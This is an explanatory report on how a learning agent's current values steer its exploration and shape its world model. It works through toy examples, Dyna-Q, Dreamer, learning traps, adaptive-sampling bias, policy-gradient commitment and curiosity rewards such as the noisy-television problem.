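# How an agent's current values steer its exploration and shape its world model

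## What values, exploration and world models are, and how they feed one another

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and changes its later behaviour in response to the results. Examples include a robot that learns to walk by trial and error and a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. Most machine-learning systems train on data that somebody else collected, but an agent collects much of its own by acting, and how it acts depends on what it favours at the time. The data then change what it predicts and often what it favours next.

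### The parts of a learning agent

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2nd ed., 2018) starts with an agent and the environment it acts on. At each step the agent is in some state (roughly, the information it has about its situation) and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights.

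Reward covers only the present moment. Since an action can cost something now and pay off later, most learners also keep a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward will follow in total. The usual total counts later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.997, a reward a thousand steps away still counts for about 5 per cent of its size. The value estimate Q(s,a) is the agent's learned guess at the average of G if it takes action a in state s.

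Some agents also have a world model, which predicts the consequences of their actions. Planning, in Sutton and Barto's usage, is any computation that uses such a model to produce or improve a policy. An agent can learn purely by trial and error, without a model or planning, but it will normally need more trials.

Exploration means taking actions whose results the agent cannot yet predict well. It competes with exploitation, which is doing what has worked so far. The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, is to take a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest estimated value.

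### Three things called "value"

"Value" can mean the reward that a training process gives, the agent's estimate of future reward, or what the agent's decisions favour. In this report, "current values" means the last of these, whether the agent stores it in weights, value estimates or written instructions. All three tend to agree in simple learners, which makes them easy to confuse.

For example, a household robot might collect dirty cups, making one trip each evening to either the kitchen or the cellar and earning one point of reward per cup. The kitchen normally has four cups, and the cellar, where the owner keeps a workshop, has ten. The robot begins with a value estimate of zero for each room, goes to the room with the higher estimate, and tosses a coin when they tie. After each trip, it moves that room's estimate halfway towards the reward it received.

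Suppose the coin sends the robot to the kitchen. The kitchen's estimate rises to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. The cellar's estimate stays at zero, so the robot never goes there. The robot prefers the kitchen only in the sense that it picks the room with the higher estimate.

Then the family goes on holiday and there are no cups in the kitchen. The reward that evening is 0, and the kitchen's value estimate drops from almost 4 to about 2. The robot still chooses the kitchen, because 2 is more than the cellar's estimate of 0. The kitchen's estimate halves again each evening but never reaches 0, so the robot visits the empty kitchen every night until the family comes home. If the owner had written "look in the cellar first" into instructions that the robot follows, its current values would have changed at once, even with the reward rule and both estimates unchanged.

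This doesn't imply that the robot wants reward. Reward is a number the training process uses to adjust the robot, and whether trained agents come to want that number is a separate question. The estimates also leave it unclear whether the robot favours kitchens themselves or favours cups and expects to find them in kitchens. A robot with a good enough world model could distinguish the two. If it cares about cups and is shown some in the cellar, it will change course. That would be a change of belief, whereas value drift is a change in how an agent ranks the same outcomes.

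### Once round the loop

Here is the robot's second evening, with the general step stated first each time.

1. **Current values choose actions.** The estimates are 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the cellar, so the robot goes to the kitchen.
2. **Actions choose data.** The robot's camera records the kitchen door, the table and four cups. It records nothing from the cellar.
3. **Data train the world model and the value estimates.** The robot's map of the kitchen improves, and the kitchen's estimate rises from 2 to 3. The cellar's estimate and the blank on the map stay as they were.
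4. **The new predictions and estimates choose the next actions.** The kitchen now leads by 3 points instead of 2. The robot can also plan a quicker route around the table, which in a real house would make kitchen trips more productive still.

The blank persists for a simple mathematical reason. Write d(s,a) for the share of the data that comes from taking action a in state s. Training a world model means reducing its average error over the data:

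average error = Σ d(s,a) × error(s,a)

Because d is zero for everything in the cellar, the model's errors about the cellar add nothing to the sum, and training does not correct them directly. A neural network can still give a planner predictions about the cellar, but it extrapolates them from the rooms in the data. An agent is in a learning trap when a false belief, such as "there is nothing in the cellar", lasts because it stops the agent from gathering the evidence against it.

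The strength of the loop depends on details that look minor, such as the robot's starting estimates. With the same house and reward rule, if both estimates had started at 10 instead of 0, the first kitchen trip would have lowered the kitchen's estimate to 7. The robot would then have tried the cellar on the second evening, found ten cups, and gone there every evening after that.

Random exploration may rarely take an agent far against its current value estimates. Suppose the robot picks a random direction out of four on a tenth of its moves, the cellar is five moves away, and turning back has the highest estimated value at every step. The probability of moving towards the cellar is then 0.1/4, or 0.025, at each step, and about one in a hundred million for five steps in a row. This is why some designers add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for surprise or novelty that the agent's own learning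 generates.

### On-policy data, stored experience and coverage

Data are on-policy when the policy being trained produced them. If the robot learns from tonight's trip and then deletes the recording, it learns on-policy, and a change in its preferences changes its training data the next day. Off-policy learning uses data from a different policy, such as a human's, another robot's or the same robot's from last month.

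Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. This slows the loop between values, exploration and world model. A robot that visited both the kitchen and the cellar in its first week and then settled on the kitchen can keep learning from its old cellar recordings, at least until newer ones replace them. Even so, the robot's past values determined which recordings it collected.

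Coverage, the set of situations and actions that the data contain, is what matters in the end. Sutton and Barto say that data from one policy b can be used to judge another policy π only if b at least occasionally takes every action that π would take. Suppose the robot's old policy b went to the cellar on one trip in twenty, and we want to know how well a policy of always going there would do. The standard correction weights each trip by its probability under π divided by its probability under b, so a cellar trip counts 1/0.05 = 20 times and a kitchen trip counts zero times. Averaged over many trips, this gives the right answer, ten cups, but the estimate is noisy because it rests on few cellar trips. If b never went to the cellar, the denominator is zero, and no reweighting can supply the missing trips.

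### The loop in a classic learner and in Dreamer

Dyna-Q, a small teaching algorithm in Sutton and Barto's book, makes every part of the loop explicit. It keeps a table of value estimates and uses them to choose actions by the ε-greedy rule. After each action, it adjusts the estimate for that action and records the result in a second table, which is its world model. To plan, it then draws n past situations and actions from the model, looks up what followed, and adjusts the value estimates as if those events had just happened again.

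In a maze of 47 squares, Sutton and Barto found that the agent needed about 25 runs to reach near-optimal performance without planning, about five with n = 5, and three with n = 50. Planning lets the agent learn far more from the same experience, but it doesn't extend that experience to new situations or actions, because Dyna-Q plans only with those it has already tried. Fifty imagined trips per evening would raise the cup robot's estimate for the kitchen faster but leave its estimate for the cellar at zero.

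Dreamer does the same with neural networks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, which has three networks: a world model that predicts the outcomes of actions, a critic that estimates the value of those outcomes, and an actor that chooses actions. *Dream to Fly* (2025), which applies Dreamer to drones that steer by camera, describes the training cycle: the agent collects data with its current policy and stores the data in a replay buffer, the world model trains on samples from the buffer, and the actor and critic then train on experience that the world model simulates.

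In that last stage, each imagined sequence runs for 16 steps and starts from a situation in the replay buffer, so the agent imagines what could follow from situations it has already been in. The rewards in these sequences are also predicted. Randomly initialised networks sometimes predicted large rewards, which delayed learning, so Hafner and colleagues initialised the output weights of the reward predictor and the critic to zero. The cup robot's starting estimate of zero is therefore realistic. To keep the actor trying different things, they add a small bonus for randomness in its choices. Trained this way, Dreamer became the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

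### Cutting the loop with a fixed dataset

Dreamer's successor, Dreamer 4, did not choose its training data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid contractors playing Minecraft, with no interaction with the game during training. The world model trained on the recordings first, and the agent then practised inside it with the main network frozen. The agent's developing preferences shaped what it imagined, but they could not change the recordings or, in that last phase, the world model's predictions. In a thousand one-hour test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and reached a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

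A fixed dataset still reflects someone's values, here those of the contractors, who went where they liked. It also has gaps. A model trained only on footage of the game's ordinary world generated poor video of the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock.

In the paper, half of the training mixture consisted of sequences in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. The researchers kept that half out of the world model's prediction training "to avoid optimistic generations", since a model that sees mostly successes will predict success too often. An agent that gathers its own data and goes mainly where it expects to do well runs a similar risk, but it has no unselected half to train on instead.

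### The loop in a language-model agent

A language-model agent has the same parts, but they are less neatly arranged. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and feeds back the results. In reinforcement learning terms, the model acts as the policy, taking in text that describes the situation and producing an action. The model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything it needs later must go into its weights through further training, into its context (the text it receives with each call), or into an outside store such as memory files.

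| Part of the loop | Dyna-Q | Dreamer, third version | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | Table of value estimates | Actor's weights | Weights, plus instructions in the context and in files |
| Exploration | Occasional random action | Randomness in the actor's choices | Randomness in the generated text; deciding to open or try something unfamiliar |
| Stored experience | Latest result of each action tried | Replay buffer | Context, logs and memory files |
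| World model | The same table of results | Neural network | Weights, plus written notes |

Schneider (2025), in *Generative to Agentic AI*, finds that after release, current agents learn over the long term mostly by rewriting their instructions, skills and stored experiences, since continuous changes to the weights tend to be unstable. An agent can therefore complete the loop within minutes by trying something, writing down what happened, and reading the note before its next attempt.

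Whether such notes belong to a world model depends partly on how the term is defined. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the classical definition, a function from the current state and an action to the next state, and argues for a wider one that includes retrieved memories and skills. The wider definition seems right here, because a note like "the tests fail unless the database is running" predicts the result of an action, just as an entry in Dyna-Q's table does. But the next line of the same file may be "the user prefers short functions", which gives the agent something to aim for. A single file can therefore hold part of the agent's world model and part of its current values, and the agent may write both.

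A coding agent with detailed notes on one folder can find it easiest to look for every bug there, and then it writes more notes on that folder. The folder it never opens is the counterpart of the cellar, but the agent is not quite as ignorant of it. The model's weights hold a great deal about what such code usually looks like, learned from text that other people wrote, so the agent begins with a rough guess about places it has never looked.

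## Errors that survive because the agent stops looking

Learning traps like the cup robot's false belief about the cellar are mostly underestimates. An agent that rates an option too high will choose it, get less than it expected and lower the rating, but an agent that rates an option too low will leave it alone, so the rating doesn't change. Given enough time, an agent corrects most of its overestimates and keeps many of its underestimates. This can happen even if the agent isn't avoiding the evidence on purpose. The false belief can be stored in a value estimate, a network's weights or a note the agent wrote to itself.

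### A good gamble that most agents give up

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option that always pays 0 and a gamble that pays +3 or −1 with equal chance. The gamble pays 1 on average, so the agent should always take it. It tries the gamble first and keeps taking it while its average payoff from the gamble is at least 0. If the average falls below 0, it switches to the safe option and learns nothing more about the gamble.

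The average is below 0 exactly when the running total is, so we can follow the total. Let q be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its present level. Half the time the next go loses, and this happens at once. The other half of the time the total rises by 3 and then has to fall by 4. Losses are always one point, so it must make that fall one point at a time, and each point has the same probability q:

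q = 1/2 + (1/2)q⁴

The equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, q = 1 and q ≈ 0.54. The first can't be right because the total tends to rise. So about 54 per cent of agents permanently abandon a gamble worth an average of one point per play. Most of them quit after a single loss, with an estimate of −1 that never changes. The other 46 per cent keep playing and learn that the gamble pays about 1. All the agents have the same aim and live in the same world, and differ only in the luck of their first few plays.

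An agent that overrates a bad gamble corrects the error by continuing to play. If a gamble pays +1 or −3 with equal chance, an agent that wins its first play will think well of it and play again until it learns from its losses that the gamble is bad. Every agent eventually drops this gamble, after 2.4 plays on average.

If the agent picks an option at random on a tenth of its steps, it still takes the good gamble about once in 20 steps after giving up on it. Its total from the gamble is exactly −1 when it gives up, and it needs an average of 2.4 random tries, or about 48 steps, to bring that back to 0 or more. It may give up again later, but never permanently, because its average from the gamble approaches 1 as the tries add up. However, it also spends 5 per cent of its steps on the safe option for as long as it runs. In the long run it earns 0.95 points a step, compared with an average of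 0.46 for agents that make no random choices.

Designers often reduce the randomness as training goes on, and how fast they reduce it can determine whether an agent ever retries an option. For example, an agent that lost its first gamble might gamble again only at random, with probability 1/t at step t. The chance that it has not gambled again by step T is then 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (T−1)/T = 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows. If the probability is 1/t² instead, it is still above zero at every step, but the chance that the agent never gambles again is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

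### The hot-stove effect and low averages

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. They show that any process that repeats what has worked becomes biased against risky and new options. People and firms can therefore seem risk-averse when they have only been learning from experience. More than half of the agents above likewise end up refusing a favourable bet, though none of them is risk-averse.

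Denrell and March also find that the bias weakens when learning is slower, less precise or more forgetful. An agent that tries the gamble at least four times before judging it gives it up for good only 22 per cent of the time. But slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. The bias also appears when an agent samples an option less often because it thinks the option inferior, without avoiding it altogether, as Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

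Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved the most general version of the effect in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. Their theorem covers any rule for choosing what to sample next that meets two conditions. First, all else equal, a higher average so far never makes the rule less likely to pick an option. Second, when the rule doesn't pick an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under such a rule, the expected average of every option, including the best, is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if the option's own results don't affect how often the agent samples it.

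Their smallest example takes three draws. Two options each pay 1 or 0, and we can set the chance of each payoff at one half. The agent draws once from each option, then draws again from the one that paid more, with ties going to the first. If the first option paid 1, the agent draws from it again, and its average becomes 0.75 in expectation. If it paid 0, the agent draws from it again only when the other option also paid 0, so its average stays at 0 in half of these cases and rises to an expected 0.25 in the other half. Overall, the first option's expected average is 0.4375, although its true mean is 0.5.

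The gap is much larger in the gamble. Averaging the final estimates of many agents would give about −0.05 for a gamble worth 1. Pooling every play instead would give a value close to 1, because the agents that kept playing supply nearly all of the plays. The bias is in what the typical agent believes, and weighting the evidence differently can remove some of it.

The theorem also covers more careful rules than greedy choice, including upper-confidence-bound methods, which favour options with few samples. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, such a method soon removed the bias in the best option's estimated value, while under greedy choice that bias levelled off but did not disappear. Under either method, options that the agent rarely picked could remain underrated for a long time.

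### When giving up is the best policy

The agent described so far ignores what another try could teach it, but an agent that takes this into account and calculates perfectly can also stop too soon. In a classic 1974 study, the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), he showed that with a finite set of prices, a seller who follows the optimal policy is generally not certain to learn the truth eventually. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) extended this to a broad class of problems, in which the agent's beliefs always settle but may not settle on the truth.

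*Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) attributes this to the opportunity cost of experimenting. Suppose an agent believes an untried option has a 5 per cent chance of giving +1 point on every go and a 95 per cent chance of giving −1, and one go would show which. The bad case contributes an expected loss of 0.95 points from that go. In the good case the agent gains 1/(1 − γ) points, where γ is the discount factor, so with γ = 0.9 the good case contributes an expected gain of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. The agent is right to leave the option alone, but it will then never get evidence that could change its belief. With γ = 0.99 the expected gain is 5 points, so the agent should try the option. One in twenty agents with γ = 0.9 will miss a good option for ever, despite making no mistake by its own standards. How much an agent values future rewards therefore affects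 what it can learn.

Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who keeps selling but never learns which of two theories of demand is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first theory and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. Both theories predict a sale half the time at p = 1, so no result at that price can favour either. A seller who always charges the price that looks best for the next customer will charge 1 when it gives the second theory a probability of two thirds. The results leave that belief unchanged, so it charges every later customer 1 as well. The best price is 0.78 if the first theory is true and 1.33 if the second is, so the seller loses 8 or 6 per cent of its possible revenue on every customer.

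### Policies that commit too early

The agents above choose actions by comparing estimates. A policy-gradient method, which trains many modern agents, instead adjusts the policy directly, making an action more probable when it has earned reward. It seldom reduces an action's probability to zero, but it can make the probability so low that the agent effectively stops trying the action.

Take two actions, a better one that pays 1 and a worse one that pays 0. The policy picks the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the number that training adjusts. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent moves θ at a speed equal to that slope. Then p changes at the slope times the speed:

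dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

This is 1/16 at p = 0.5 and about 1/10,000 at p = 0.01, so learning is about 640 times slower at p = 0.01. An agent that goes from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 spends almost nine tenths of that time reaching p = 0.1.

Part of this slowness comes from the agent choosing its own data. If a teacher named the right action every time, the same policy would learn at speed p(1 − p)², only 13 times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. The remaining factor of about 50 arises because an agent that chooses its own actions tries the better one once in a hundred steps at p = 0.01, compared with once in two at p = 0.5. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traces the stalls in its learners to this extra factor of p.

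They also show how it gets worse when one network has to learn several things. Suppose a robot should turn left in the mornings and right in the evenings, and it has a separate weight for each time of day plus a shared weight for turning left in general. Let J₁ be its success rate in the evenings and J₂ its success rate in the mornings. In their equations, J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

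The first term is ordinary learning, and the second is the effect of morning practice on the shared weight. With J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.3, the rate is about −0.005 for the evenings, while the same equation gives +0.08 for the mornings, so the robot gets worse in the evenings as it improves in the mornings. By the time it has mastered the mornings and this effect fades, it hardly ever turns right in the evenings and takes a very long time to learn to. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference. In their two-task problem, more than half of low-ability starting points lie in a region where one task improves while the other gets worse. With eight tasks, performance rose in steps, and each plateau was far longer than the one before.

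The stalls disappeared when Schaul and colleagues gave each task its own network, and also when they kept the shared network but gathered data with a uniformly random policy. So competition for weights is harmful here mainly because a weak skill produces little data to improve it with. The exact results are for very small problems, though, and the researchers point out that many complex reinforcement learners don't stall this way, perhaps because common engineering tricks prevent it.

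A policy can also commit permanently to the worse action because of its baseline, a number that most policy-gradient methods subtract from each reward so that training strengthens an action only when its reward exceeds the baseline. The baseline is usually meant to reduce noise, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that it has other effects. The paper takes the same two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and sets the baseline at −1. Even the worse action's reward exceeds this baseline, so each time the agent picks that action, the agent becomes more likely to pick it again.

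Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates for rarer actions. With a step size of 0.5 and a policy that starts undecided, picking the worse action four times in a row lowers the better action's probability from 50 to under 6 per cent. This happens 28 per cent of the time. Picking the better action once would then raise θ by about 18, and the agent would choose it almost every time afterwards, but each further worse pick makes that less likely. The researchers prove that the agent has a positive probability of picking the worse action for ever. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the agent ended up on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

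This is the 1/t² example again, except that here training itself reduces the randomness. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses a measure called the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of all other actions falls if the agent picks the same action every time. If it falls faster than 1/t, say as 1/t², the agent may never pick another action. The paper finds that the natural gradient reaches the best policy when the baseline is the agent's own value estimate. The worse action then gives less reward than the agent expects on average, so training makes it less likely. Chung and colleagues had seen the same in earlier experiments and call the value estimate an optimistic baseline.

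### People who avoid the wrong bees

Psychologists have looked for learning traps in people by comparing two groups. One group sees the result of an option only after choosing it, and the other sees the result either way. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) asked 101 people to play beekeepers. Each hive held one of 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. The quarter of the varieties with a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and double wings, were dangerous. Harvesting from a hive earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and cost 10 cents if they were dangerous, while avoiding the hive earned nothing. The players encountered each variety four times and then took a surprise test without feedback.

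Players fall into this trap because of what they attend to, not because of an unlucky draw, since the payoffs have no randomness. A player who has noticed only that six-legged bees sometimes sting does well to avoid their hives, which are dangerous half the time and lose the player 4 cents on average. Every hive the player still visits is friendly, so the rule looks perfect even though it gives up a third of the available honey.

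Players who saw results only for the hives they visited chose correctly on 71.5 per cent of test trials, compared with 81.5 per cent for those who saw every result. Their choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, at 83 per cent compared with 74. They guessed that 36 per cent of hives were dangerous, while the others guessed 28 per cent. The true figure was 25 per cent. The difference between the groups' guesses was borderline significant, and their average points did not differ reliably.

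In the same paper's computer simulations, a standard model of how people learn categories fell into the trap when it received results only for the bees it approached. It avoided the trap when it received the same number of results for randomly chosen bees. So the problem came from letting the model's own choices determine which bees it got feedback on, not from too little feedback. A model that could not shift its attention between features also avoided the trap, though it learned more slowly.

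In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Russell Fazio and colleagues (2004), players of a game chose which beans to eat. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and players learned whether a bean was good or bad only by eating it. Rich and Gureckis cite the experiment as finding that people who learn this way come to believe their surroundings are worse than they are, which is consistent with the beekeepers' guesses.

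In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) ran a larger series of experiments and tried several changes to the task that they expected to help, but people still fell into the trap. Fewer than a quarter of players with choice-dependent feedback learned the two-feature rule, while most of those with full feedback did. The result seems solid, since FORRT's public atlas of replications lists two replications and one reproduction in its entry *The limits of learning*. Two of the three succeeded and one had a mixed outcome.

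The simpler trap, in which one unlucky result leads people to avoid a gamble with random outcomes, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory, as Rich and Gureckis acknowledged in 2015. People seem to value information for its own sake, at least in easy tasks. In the bee game, players who had to visit a hive to learn about it visited more hives at the start than players who got the information without having to visit. Age may also matter. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better.

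### Ways out of a trap, and what they cost

The standard way to ensure that an agent corrects such errors is to have it keep trying every action. In 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning, a standard way of learning a table of value estimates, converges to the correct values if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Chung and colleagues prove a similar result for the natural policy gradient. If the agent gathers data with a separate policy and reweights the results, it reaches the best action whatever the baseline, provided that the smallest probability the separate policy gives any action shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. Choosing a fixed share of actions at random meets this condition.

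These theorems concern what happens in the limit, so they don't guarantee that an agent will find the cellar within its lifetime, and random steps rarely take it far. They also assume that the agent survives its experiments. A robot that keeps trying every action near a staircase could fall down it.

Optimism, like the starting estimates of 10 that sent the cup robot to the cellar, is often less wasteful. In the gamble, an optimistic agent could count one imaginary win of 3 points in its average. It would then give up only if its real total fell to −4, which has a probability of q⁴, or about 9 per cent. The table compares this with the other rules, for the good gamble (+3 or −1) and the bad one (+1 or −3).

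| Rule | Agents that drop the good gamble for ever | Average loss on the bad gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from the first go | 54% | 2.4 points |
| Take at least four goes before judging | 22% | 5.0 points |
| Count one imaginary win | 9% | 5.1 points |
| Choose at random on a tenth of steps | 0% | About 0.05 points a step, without end |

For about the same loss of reward, optimism prevents more errors than patience does. It still leaves some agents stuck, because the imaginary win is fixed and enough bad luck can outweigh it. Upper-confidence-bound methods avoid this by adding a bonus to each option that slowly grows while the agent doesn't try it.

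In large problems, it is hard to know where to be optimistic. A table can hold a high starting value for the cellar until the robot goes there. A neural network has no separate entry for the cellar, so training on the kitchen may lower its estimates for both. Many systems add a bonus to the reward in unfamiliar places, but Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent can receive this bonus only after visiting a place. The bonus therefore encourages a second visit but does little to bring about the first. Their method adds the bonus directly to the value estimate, using the errors of a set of networks that learn to predict random targets. These errors tend to be large for actions the agent has never taken.

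In Thompson sampling, the agent makes each choice by drawing one plausible value for every option from its current beliefs and picking the option with the highest draw. If it gives an option a 10 per cent chance of being the best, it tries that option about a tenth of the time, so it explores more where it is less sure. This works only if the agent's beliefs reflect how uncertain it should be. If a network wrongly gives the cellar a low value with little uncertainty, it will almost never draw a value high enough to send the robot there. Bootstrap DQN approximates Thompson sampling by training many value networks and following one of them for a whole episode. Wahab and colleagues consider it laborious because it seems to need a large set of networks and a decision about how often to switch between them. They note that most work still uses ε-greedy.

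Many agents probably also explore by accident. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the top-rated action changes during training. They studied DQN-type agents, which learn value estimates with a deep network, on Atari games. A single update changed the top-rated action in roughly 10 per cent of states. More than 50 practitioners had estimated how many updates such a change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. The changes continued after scores had stopped improving, so most were probably not improvements.

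To see whether this churn helps exploration, the researchers stopped the agent's random actions by setting ε to zero after the first 2 per cent of training. On many games the agents learned about as well as before. In another version, the agent acted on an old copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the churn from its behaviour. This sometimes lowered scores even when the agent still took random actions. When the researchers removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games.

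A deep network can escape some traps that would hold a table of estimates forever. In a network, unlike in the cup robot's table, an update about the kitchen also shifts the cellar's estimate, and may occasionally make it the highest. However, Schaul and colleagues expect this churn to favour actions whose estimates are already close to the best, which would make it least useful for an option that the agent rates far too low. Churn also depends on details that designers change for other reasons. It dropped sharply when the researchers replaced deep learning with a linear method partway through training.

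## Curiosity as something an agent values

With starting estimates of 10, the cup robot goes to the cellar because it expects cups there. It would stay away if it had no use for cups, so its exploration is a means of getting them. Designers can also reward learning for its own sake, by giving an agent an intrinsic reward for surprise, novelty or control over its surroundings. With enough training, the agent may come to seek information even when it has no other use for it.

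### Knowledge the agent can never use

When exploration is only a means to an end, we can calculate what it is worth. Suppose the robot has one evening left before its owner replaces it. The kitchen has four cups, and the robot thinks the cellar has a 30 per cent chance of holding ten cups and a 70 per cent chance of holding none. The cellar would yield 3 cups on average, so the robot should go to the kitchen and collect 4. If it could first look through the cellar window, it would go to the cellar if the cups were there and to the kitchen otherwise. It would then collect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 cups on average, so the look is worth 5.8 − 4 = 1.8 cups.

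Suppose the robot can look through the window only after its last trip. Nothing it sees can affect a later choice, so a robot that values only cups wouldn't give up even a hundredth of a cup to look. Yet the look provides as much information as before: it removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty from a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities of 30% and 70%. A robot that values information for its own sake would still give something up to look. Such curiosity is called terminal, while curiosity that serves another goal is called instrumental.

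This test shows what the robot's decisions favour but not how they came to favour it. The robot may look through every window because doing so often led to cups in training, even though nobody gave it an intrinsic reward. Conversely, a robot whose designers rewarded surprise may have learned only to visit the two rooms where surprises used to occur, and may ignore the window.

Designers usually reward curiosity for instrumental reasons. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues reward surprise because it can lead an agent to learn skills that might be useful later. The agent can therefore value curiosity as an end while the people who train it treat it as a means. If the agent finds a source of reward that teaches it nothing, pursuing that reward no longer serves the designers' purpose.

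### Surprise and the noisy television

Pathak and colleagues compute their intrinsic reward from the error in the agent's own predictions:

intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features of next state − actual features‖²

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, the features are a network's summary of what the agent sees, and η sets the size of the reward. The agent gets the most reward where its world model's predictions are least accurate, so it goes there and gathers data. As the model improves, the reward fades. An agent that received only this reward crossed a significant part of the first level of the video game Super Mario Bros.

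The method fails when the model can't improve. The standard example, which Pathak and colleagues take from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is the noisy television, a screen of random static. An agent that seeks surprise may watch it forever because it can never learn to predict the static.

We can work this out for the cup robot in a room with a doorbell and a television. The bell rings whenever the robot presses it. The screen turns white or black at random each time the robot looks. The robot predicts each result with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "it will ring" or "it will be white". Both predictions start at 0.5 and move halfway towards the result after each try. The table shows the squared error of each prediction and the learning progress, which is the fall in error from one try to the next. For the screen, both figures are averages over many robots.

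| Try | Bell: error | Screen: error | Bell: progress | Screen: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.188 | −0.063 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.047 | −0.016 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.328 | 0.012 | −0.004 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the prediction error, the bell gives the robot a total reward of 1/3, however often the robot presses it. The screen soon gives a reward of 1/3 for every look. Better learning wouldn't stop the robot from going back to the screen. If the robot averaged all its past results, its prediction would settle at the correct value of 0.5, and each look would still give a reward of 0.25.

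Pathak and colleagues try to solve this by choosing what the agent has to predict. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze, which it can't predict and doesn't need to. They argue that good features should cover the things an agent controls and the things that can affect it, such as another driver's car, but leave out the leaves. To learn such features, they train a network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. Leaves or a television across the room don't help with that task, so training doesn't encourage the network to include them in its features.

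But the other driver's car reveals little about the agent's own actions either, so this training doesn't clearly push the network to represent it, even though the car could hit the agent. A television with a remote control causes another problem. If a button brings up a random channel, a change of picture reveals that the agent pressed it. Training then pushes the network to represent the picture, but the agent still can't predict which one will come next.

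### Rewarding progress instead of error

If learning progress is the reward, the robot presses the bell a few times and then loses interest in both objects. The screen gives a slightly negative reward at first and none in the long run. Pathak and colleagues trace the idea to a 1991 paper by Schmidhuber, and a well-known later version comes from Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007). An agent with this reward collects data from whatever it is currently getting better at predicting.

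The robot has to measure its progress on fresh results. If it instead checked how much better it could now predict the screen it had just seen, it would appear to make progress for ever. Moving halfway towards a result cuts the error on that result to a quarter, so the screen would appear to yield 0.25 points of progress per look. Fresh results are noisy too, and the robot must average many of them to distinguish a real fall in error from luck. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

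Slow starts are another difficulty for an agent that seeks progress. A policy-gradient learner hardly improves at a skill while it rarely picks the right action, so early practice would earn the agent almost no reward. It would probably switch to something easier, however useful the skill might eventually be.

### Counting visits and imitating a random network

The simplest intrinsic reward is based on how rarely the agent has visited a state, not on its predictions. A common formula is 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. After 100 visits to the kitchen and one to the cellar, the reward is 0.1 for the kitchen and 1 for the cellar. An agent that follows this reward spreads its visits more evenly, whether or not there is anything to learn.

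The television's effect on this agent depends on what counts as a state. It makes no difference if each room is a state, but if each camera image is a state, a screen of 100 random black or white dots can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, so practically every look is a first visit and earns the full reward. Since an agent with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, designers often use pseudo-counts, which also raise a state's count when the agent visits similar states.

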